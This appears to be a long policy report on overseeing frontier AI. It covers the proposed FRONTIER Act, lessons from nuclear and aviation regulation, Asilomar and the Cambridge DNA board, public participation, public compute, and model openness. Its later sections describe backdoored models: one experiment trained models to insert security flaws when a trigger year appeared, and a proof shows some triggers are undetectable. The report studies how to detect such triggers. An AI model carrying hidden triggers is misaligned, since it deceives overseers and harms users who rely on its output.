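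A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew a final order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The power to suspend is the strongest in the bill and would have allowed the government to stop a test like OpenAI's if anyone had recognised the danger in time.

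For less urgent failures, fines run up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine for a single violation might have little effect on it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

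The original bill would also pre-empt state law, so states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, probably including those invoked in Bonta's suit. Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, argues that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. That is a fair argument for common definitions and reporting forms, but removing the states' own rules also removes a second overseer that might act when the federal government does not. The bill would partly offset this loss by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce parts of the Act.

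In November, Trahan revised her plan to preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) mentions a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

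The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), neither the state lawmaker nor the privacy advocate on the panel expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### When a regulator promotes the industry

Regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that only a handful of firms attended the briefing on the US government's review framework, and that smaller and open-source laboratories fear the framework could favour "government-approved" closed models.

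The US Atomic Energy Commission is a useful test of the objection because Congress gave it a conflict of interest. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety.

Two years later, a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers wrote that they did not have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the advisers' letter from the public. It argued that the group could settle the open questions before applying to run the reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

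The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had seen the problem and judged it sensibly, but the commission also wanted private reactors to succeed. In the early 1970s, some of its researchers testified that they doubted its rules for emergency cooling. In 1974, Congress split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency.

The split did not change attitudes immediately. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator. A valve had stuck open, and operators, misled by their instruments, had cut back the cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed on a clear warning.

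The regulator then stationed its own inspectors at every nuclear site, with free access to the plant. They resemble the evaluators embedded at AI developers, except that a plant's owner cannot refuse to have them back. Even with this access, the regulator's staff drafted an order in 2001 to close the Davis-Besse plant for an inspection, then let the plant keep running until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a liner less than half an inch thick. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part because it wanted to limit the owner's financial losses.

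Separating the promotion of an industry from its regulation removes one source of pressure on the regulator but leaves the others. AI regulators do not have even this separation. The FRONTIER Act would place its new Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to promote American business, and the EU's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and supports European AI development.

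When the commission withheld its advisers' letter, it mainly hid the fact that it had overruled them. Officials have good reason to classify the details of a hacking test, because a developer who knew them could train its model to pass and a criminal could learn which skills matter. Those reasons do not justify classifying the definition of a covered model, the number of models reviewed or the officials' overall conclusions.

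A government can also turn its powers on critics. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Secretary of Energy voided that decision in 2022, citing a flawed process. A hostile official could suspend an AI company's model because its chief executive had annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, since the Secretary must put the grounds for an order in writing, justify it at a hearing and report to Congress, and the developer can go to court. An unpublished framework offers much less protection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

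### When a regulator borrows the company's experts

A government agency will rarely know as much about a new model as the people who built it, and it cannot match their pay. On the panel Keith covered, Alan Butler, who directs a privacy group, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise to oversee AI. One option is to let qualified outsiders do much of the checking.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve designs and tests on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff to do all this work itself. American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade before that, so delegation can evidently coexist with a high level of safety.

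Delegation failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, the company made the software more powerful and extended it to slower flight, but some FAA staff who needed to know about these changes were unaware of them. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten Boeing employees who did delegated work reported pressure that might interfere with it.

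A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason and killed 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day and the FAA two days after that.

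The FAA first failed to see the problem because Boeing controlled what the agency knew. But better disclosure alone would not have been enough, since after the Lion Air crash the FAA had its own frightening estimate of the risk and still didn't ground the 737 MAX fleet. China and Europe grounded the plane before the United States did, which shows the value of having several regulators.

Congress tightened aircraft certification in 2020, concentrating on design. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA approves the employees who do delegated work, and the law forbids managers from interfering with them. But in January 2024 a manufacturing fault caused a panel to blow out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. Investigators blamed Boeing and found that the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated problems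 in the company's records.

AI verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent of the company they check than Boeing's authorised employees were. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, which the Gujarat auditors lacked.

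It might also encourage a verifier to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, and a serious warning could then get lost among trivial ones. Each very large developer would also still hire its own verifier. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, told the panel that Utah lawmakers are looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Having the government assign verifiers and pay them from an industry levy would address these conflicts more directly.

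### Delay

Oversight can also delay models that would have done no harm. Suppose developers submit 400 models for approval over ten years and 20 are dangerous. A regulator that stops 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones will stop 16 dangerous models and 38 safe ones. About 70% of the models it stops would be safe, even though it judges most models correctly. Developers would have some reason to complain, but if a single dangerous release could kill thousands of people, delaying 38 safe models may be well worth it.

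Delays also grow longer when few people can do the checking. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of approved assessors could keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this concern. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also deterred applicants. The FRONTIER Act limits the problem by requiring verifiers only for the very largest developers, who can best withstand delays.

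A government can also act too slowly to help. Without a new finding, a provisional and a final order under the Act would together last at most 135 days. The best open model recently trailed the best closed one by 93 days. If that gap held, another developer might reach the same capability before the order expired. An emergency order would mainly provide time to repair the model or prepare defences.

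### What public authority adds to an audit

Only a public authority can impose checks on a developer that doesn't want them, and the companies most in need of inspection may be the least likely to invite it. A law that binds all developers also makes it less of a competitive disadvantage to pause and fix a fault, because rivals must undergo the same checks. A government inspector can keep returning after a critical report, and a court can punish a company for hiding evidence. With well-funded inspectors, a state could plausibly guarantee the detection of known kinds of misconduct and offer a remedy for much of the ordinary damage.

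These powers do not give officials a way to measure how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe. A law also cannot make officials act on a warning, and both the FAA and the nuclear regulator hesitated when acting would have cost a company money. A national regulator has little power over a developer abroad, even though people in the regulator's country may be able to download that developer's model.

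## Public participation and publicly owned AI

A regulator acts on the public's behalf, but the public may have no say in what it does. Some proposals would involve the public more directly, and people use "public" to describe three different arrangements.

When a company or government consults citizens, it asks for their views and then decides for itself. It usually does this to gain legitimacy, meaning that people accept a decision as fairly made even if they dislike it, and to learn about local harms that officials would overlook. A company or government can also let citizens decide, as a court does with a jury, and must then follow their choice. Under public ownership, a state or public university owns a model or the computers that train it, mainly so that researchers and governments depend less on a few companies.

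None of these is the same as safety. A town can vote fairly, after a long debate, to build houses on a flood plain, and the houses will still flood. But residents may have useful knowledge, such as how high the river rose in past floods. The early history of genetic engineering has examples of both the value and the limits of consulting the public.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, but postponed the experiment after other scientists objected.

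In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The moratorium was voluntary and was meant to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them.

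In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume work. Berg chose the guests. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent a letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. On the last morning they approved a statement that let most work resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Only four or five people voted against it.

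The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and called for weakened organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, but private companies could ignore them.

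### The Cambridge board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the university announced a public meeting in a brief newspaper notice that didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory and alerted a city councillor. After a local newspaper put the story on its cover, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, called hearings. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

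According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the disagreement was among biologists, and most of them had already taken a side.

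Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They were the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun from a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People. None of them did laboratory research, but several knew a good deal about medicine. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for their safety committees' reports and laboratory plans, but formally it could only advise.

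In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions that included health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge also required those safety committees to include laboratory technicians. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the council rejected Vellucci's amendment to ban the research, then voted unanimously to make all eight of the board's proposals law. P4 experiments became illegal in the city.

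Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that its members had educated themselves very successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Time's *DOOMSDAY* called the new standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but they still stopped some work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade experiments that the NIH allowed.

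### Old pipes and a forgotten law

Cambridge soon neglected its own rules. Scheffler found that by 1979 the city committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules. A 1978 ordinance had also repealed them by accident. This was discovered only in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

Biogen then helped to revive the rules. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Cambridge had already debated the issue, while other towns might ban its work without warning. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The city settled for an annual inspection. Another company, Genetics Institute, had tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. A founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made, but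 failed to persuade the roughly 200 residents the company met. It eventually moved to Cambridge too.

The most useful local knowledge was about drains. When the board reconvened to examine Biogen's plans, it learned through its questions that many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were known to leak into basements. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before it reached the sewer. In June 1982 a technician nevertheless poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and Biogen's president took samples from the drains himself. The company said the bacteria were not dangerous.

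None of the disasters discussed at Asilomar had happened when Fredrickson wrote fifteen years later. This doesn't show that the rules prevented them, because if the technique was never very dangerous, the outcome would have been the same under almost any rules. The better evidence for the board is that nine residents understood a technical dispute well enough to set conditions that both sides could respect.

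A city could enforce those conditions because a laboratory needs buildings, permits and drains. A councillor who supported the research pointed out that scientists could otherwise do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. An AI developer also needs land, electricity and water for its data centres, so a town can bargain over noise or water use. But refusing a permit would probably move the data centre elsewhere, and the town's residents would still be exposed to the same model.

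### What Asilomar left off the agenda

Asilomar's organisers asked which experiments were hazardous and how to contain them, but not who should own the technology, whether anyone should use it to alter human beings, or who should decide. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces how worries about engineering human nature, prominent around 1970, gave way to worries about escaped microbes and the regulation of research.

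The scientists also left out biological weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that they thought a recent international treaty had largely settled the matter. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly expanding its weapons programme, and safer laboratories would not have stopped it.

Narrowing the agenda at Asilomar did make agreement easier. Twenty-five years later, veterans of the meeting met with ethicists, historians and officials, and the group agreed that the original had succeeded only because it kept to safety, according to a participant's account in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). But Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* calls Asilomar a poor model for governing gene editing,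 which it says needs wider deliberation.

A short agenda helps a group finish, but it also lets the people who write it settle the larger questions in advance. Including lay members doesn't automatically correct this. The Cambridge board also said the philosophical issues of genetic engineering were beyond its scope.

### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. The experiment built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits them better. Those judgments guide further training.

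*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which about 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, so the average participant voted on only about 3% of them. The organisers selected statements with broad support, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles.

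*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The organisers tried to reduce the problem by grouping voters with similar opinions and favouring statements that each group supported. A simplified version of the score multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose 700 voters belong to one group and 300 to another. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one approve a statement, it has 72% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 65% of each group approves has 65% support overall but scores 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42, so it ranks higher. The method protects a minority that is large and distinct enough to form its own group, but does much less for a few wheelchair users scattered among 1,000 voters.

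About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid. Researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability.

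So public input did not make this model worse, and in one respect made it better. But the tests could not show whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) tested this for constitutional models, which it noted nobody had yet done. Models trained this way did well on principles about what to avoid but had trouble with principles about what to do, the kind the public had favoured.

Anthropic had not promised to use the result, but it later took one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the public's constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers. It then changed some of its rules for model behaviour and declined other changes. In both cases the company chose the question and kept the final decision. Neither company asked participants whether it should train a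 more capable model, or what its agents should be allowed to do inside the company.

### Citizens' panels on AI

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people, gives them time and expert evidence, and asks for recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a European panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states. The panel met three times over three months and produced 23 recommendations. AI was only one of its topics, alongside social media, citizenship education and inequality. The European Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, so it remains free to ignore any of them.

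Britain has also held an advisory consultation, on a narrower question. The medicines regulator MHRA (2026) published research for a national commission on AI in healthcare, including public deliberative sessions run by a health charity and a call for evidence that drew 760 responses. One of the main themes was support for monitoring AI products after hospitals start using them, which is sensible because a system that worked in trials may do worse on a different hospital's patients.

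Random selection is better for making a panel legitimate than for gathering local knowledge. If a harm affects 1% of the population, a random panel of 150 has a 78% chance of including at least one affected person. If it affects one person in 1,000, the chance is 14%. A national panel would almost certainly include no one from a few streets with leaking sewers, so an organiser who wants to hear from those residents has to invite them directly.

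In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) gives the main argument for involving the public more. Nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but they don't much trust the federal government or technology executives. Rules from either may therefore lack public support, which involving citizens could help build.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans that would choose three constitutions for AI models. Members would receive three months of training and then serve for two years. AI companies and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

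This would give the council real influence, but it would choose among documents others wrote, after training designed by government and industry experts. Those experts could narrow the debate, much as Asilomar's organisers did. A company could also forgo federal contracts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model could train it to follow a different constitution.

### Publicly owned models and computers

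The best-known public model is Apertus, which Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It is fully open, so outsiders can study its weights, training code and training data. The wider Swiss AI Initiative started with about 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, a public supercomputer.

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so Kimi K3 is 40 times larger than the bigger one. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that it roughly matched Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size, on general language tests. But Meta had released Llama 3.1 more than a year earlier, and even then it was not the most capable model available. The larger Apertus learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computing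 needed at six operations per weight per piece, or

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training Apertus, Switzerland's public model, took about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. Apertus was designed for openness, many languages and respect for copyright, so its smaller scale is a failure only if Switzerland wanted a frontier model.

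Other governments have concentrated on computers that researchers can share. The figures below come mostly from California Compute, a site that advocates for the Californian scheme.

| Scheme | Money | Size and status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | A federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years | Pilot since January 2024, with computing power equal to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
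| CalCompute (California) | None until the legislature provides it | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |
| Empire AI (New York) | $400 million | Shared by a group of universities |
| AI Research Resource (United Kingdom) | £300 million | For researchers based in the UK |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | €7 billion for 2021–2027 | 15 "AI factories" planned by 2026, free for researchers |

CalCompute comes from the same law as California's disclosure rules. The California Legislature asked a consortium to estimate the cost of a public computing cluster, suggest who might pay for it, and recommend who should run it and on what terms.

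These schemes are too small to compete with the leading companies. The American pilot can perform at most about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If a training run used 40% of that capacity, which is a common rate, it would occupy the whole pilot for about two years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and no other researcher could use the pilot during that time.

Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. With 48 chips per copy to leave working space, the pilot could run about 100 copies at once. That is enough for serious safety research on open-weight models without a developer's permission. The research would not be fully independent of industry, however, because the pilot relies partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

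### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few of them could afford alone. For years, people have called for an AI counterpart, by which they mean at least two different things.

Some want a well-funded public laboratory that would compete with AI companies, but nobody has built one yet. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European one would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. By comparison, CERN's members contribute a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. In February 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" and compared the plan to CERN, but the gigafactories are data centres built with private partners.

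Others, including Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in 2023, have proposed a single international laboratory that would do the most dangerous work while everyone else stopped. It would resemble the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the 1946 Baruch Plan more than CERN, which has never had a monopoly on physics. It would also face the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan.

CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A publicly owned frontier AI laboratory would have trouble meeting the requirement to share results. If it trained a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing the weights would be dangerous, but keeping them secret would make the laboratory much like a closed company, apart from its public ownership.

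### Would a public owner be more careful?

Supporters of public ownership expect a public laboratory to take more time over safety, share what it learns and refuse profitable but harmful work. Such a laboratory has no shareholders, and its budget need not depend on beating a rival to market, whereas a company that delays a model loses sales and may lose its lead.

This argument is sound for profit, but governments have other reasons to hurry. The state-owned nuclear programmes of the 1940s raced even though they had no shareholders. In December 1949, three months after the United States learned of the first Soviet bomb, the government-owned Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, apparently to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The release was hundreds of times larger than the amount that escaped at Three Mile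 Island in 1979. The government didn't warn nearby residents, who found out only in 1986, when it released old documents about the plant.

Hanford's neighbours were citizens of the country whose government owned the plant, but that gave them no practical control over it. A government that owned the most capable AI model could likewise classify the model's failures as military secrets, or use it to monitor political opponents. The government would also have to assess its own work. California can at least sue OpenAI, whereas people who sue a government over a secret programme may never see the evidence.

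Ownership by several countries would make some of these abuses harder, since each could object to what the others did. Independent inspectors and courts would help for the same reason they help with private companies. The Swiss developers could publish almost everything about Apertus partly because nobody expected it to provide a military or commercial advantage. If a later version came close to the frontier, its owners would face much of the pressure that companies face now.

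## Degrees of openness and what each lets outsiders check

People use "open" both for fully open models such as Apertus and for models released with little more than their weights, but outsiders can check far more about a fully open model.

### Levels of access and parts of a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. At the most closed level, outsiders may not know that the model exists. At the other five, the developer releases the model in stages, lets people use it on a website, provides access through an API, offers the weights for download, or publishes everything.

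A model can move between these levels, sometimes without its developer intending it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months. In 2022 Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

A single scale also hides that developers can release the parts of a model separately. For example, a developer could publish its training data but keep the weights private. Each part lets outsiders check different things.

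| Part | What an outsider can check with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, through a service | How the system answers the requests the outsider tries | Its behaviour on other requests, and whether an answer came from the model or a filter around it |
| Weights | How the model behaves without the developer's filters, and how fine-tuning changes it | What the model learned from, and most of what its internal calculations mean |
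| Training code | The method the developer claims to have used | Whether the developer ran this code, and on what data |
| Training data | Whether a text is in the published collection | Whether the developer also used data it did not publish |
| Training records, such as logs and intermediate versions of the model | Whether rerunning part of the training produces the next saved version | Additions too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between computers |
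| Evaluation results, with the questions and scoring code | Whether the same model gets the same score again | Whether the test measures the danger that matters |

Anyone with the weights can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Two researchers can use it to confirm that they tested the same model, and a hospital can use it to confirm that its copy matches the one the developer published. The hospital can't use it to check whether the original was sound. Customers of a paid service have no file to fingerprint, so the developer could replace the model without their knowledge.

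### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release all of the training data.

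*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative's answers to common questions, explains this exception. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a law that permits training on a copyrighted book may not permit sharing the book. The developer must therefore share the data it legally can, say where others can get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. The organisation argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics reply that people cannot fully reproduce or inspect a system without its data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition but called data sharing contentious.

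The two sides have partly different purposes. The Open Source Initiative asked what people need to modify a system, and a good description of private data may be enough for that. Someone who wants to check the developer's claims needs the data itself, because the description is also a claim by the developer.

The Linux Foundation's *Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on data. It sorts releases into three classes. Class III requires the model's weights, its architecture and some documentation, including evaluation results. Class II adds the code for training and testing. Class I adds the training data, the code used to prepare it, and intermediate versions of the model. White and colleagues acknowledge that a Class III release is not transparent enough for outsiders to confirm all of the developer's claims.

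The two standards can therefore rate the same model differently. A medical model trained on confidential records could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition but would reach only Class II. A model released with its weights and documentation but no training code could reach Class III, yet would not meet that definition.

Licences also cause disagreement. Solaiman counts the language model BLOOM as fully open, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people use it. White and colleagues treat openness as a yes-or-no question about licences and grade only how complete a release is, though Tse and colleagues describe both standards as treating openness as a spectrum. Licences also matter for oversight. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some major open-weight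 developers impose legal terms that hinder good-faith safety testing.

Developers classify their own models under the Linux Foundation's framework, and anyone who disagrees can file a dispute. A badge on a model's download page therefore reflects the developer's own assessment, not an audit, and still needs to be checked.

### Was a hazardous topic left out?

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-4.5 in 2025 but kept its training data private. The same year, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released Olmo 3 with its data, code, intermediate versions, training logs and evaluation tools (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

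Casper and colleagues looked for safety measures in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models. Six reports mentioned selecting data for safety, at least briefly. GLM-4.5's did not, though its developer, Z.ai, may have done so without reporting it.

Suppose Z.ai claimed it had removed everything about nerve agents from GLM's training data. Outsiders could question the model about nerve agents, and fine-tune it on related chemistry to see whether more knowledge surfaced. Detailed, correct answers would be strong evidence against the claim, but poor answers would only weakly support it.

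In principle, a developer could prove cryptographically that it had excluded certain data from training, without revealing the data it did use. Casper and colleagues say such proofs currently require too much computing to be practical for training runs with trillions of pieces of data and billions of weights.

With Olmo, an outsider can search the training data. If the developers claimed to have removed every document about making nerve agents, finding one would refute the claim. Proving there are none is harder, because Olmo's main collection contains about 6 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. A keyword search misses paraphrases and text in other languages. If 50,000 documents covered the topic and a more sophisticated search caught 99% of them, it would still miss 500.

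The outsider also has to establish that the developers trained on the data they published. If the saved versions contain everything needed to resume training, the outsider can rerun the stretch between two of them and compare the result with the later one. Suppose the developers had secretly added data to 5 of 100 equal stretches. Rerunning 20 stretches chosen at random would have a 68% chance of including at least one of those five. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Olmo 3 model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million to rent, so rerunning a fifth of it would cost about $550,000. Even if the rerun included an altered stretch, a few added documents might change the weights too little to notice.

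Leaving a topic out of training also doesn't guarantee that a model will be unable to answer questions about it. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had learned little about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

### Is a hidden behaviour absent?

A model can behave well until a particular word or situation triggers harmful behaviour. In an experiment published in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

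An outsider who doesn't know the trigger can't find it by trying every possibility. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences. Testing a million every second would take about 10 billion years.

With the weights, a tester can search for bad answers more efficiently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, discuss attacks based on gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A tester can use gradients to adjust the input step by step towards one that produces a bad answer, instead of guessing. This works for both GLM and Olmo. Olmo's data is also published, so the tester can look for the examples that taught the model the behaviour.

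In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is encouraging evidence for openness, but the researchers had built the model for the exercise, and the teams knew there was something to find. Someone examining an ordinary release doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so they have to decide when to stop looking.

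There may be no search for hidden behaviours that always works. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a malicious developer can plant a hidden trigger in certain simple kinds of model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect the trigger, even if the tester has the weights and training data. The proof does not cover large language models, but outsiders still cannot rule out hidden behaviours with either GLM's weights or Olmo's fuller release.

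### Can others reproduce the evaluation?

Outsiders can rerun a published test on either model if they have the questions, the scoring code and the exact settings, but they may still misinterpret a matching score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of mathematics problem, but its training data included a fifth of the test questions and their answers. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. Everyone who reruns the test will get 68% and may conclude that the model is better than it is.

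With GLM, outsiders can write new test questions and see whether the score drops, but they can't search the training data for the original ones. With Olmo, they can do both. Ettinger and colleagues warn that leaked questions can distort research as well as scores. Researchers found that some open-weight models improved about as much when rewarded with signals unrelated to correct answers as they did with proper rewards. This may be because the models had already seen the test questions.

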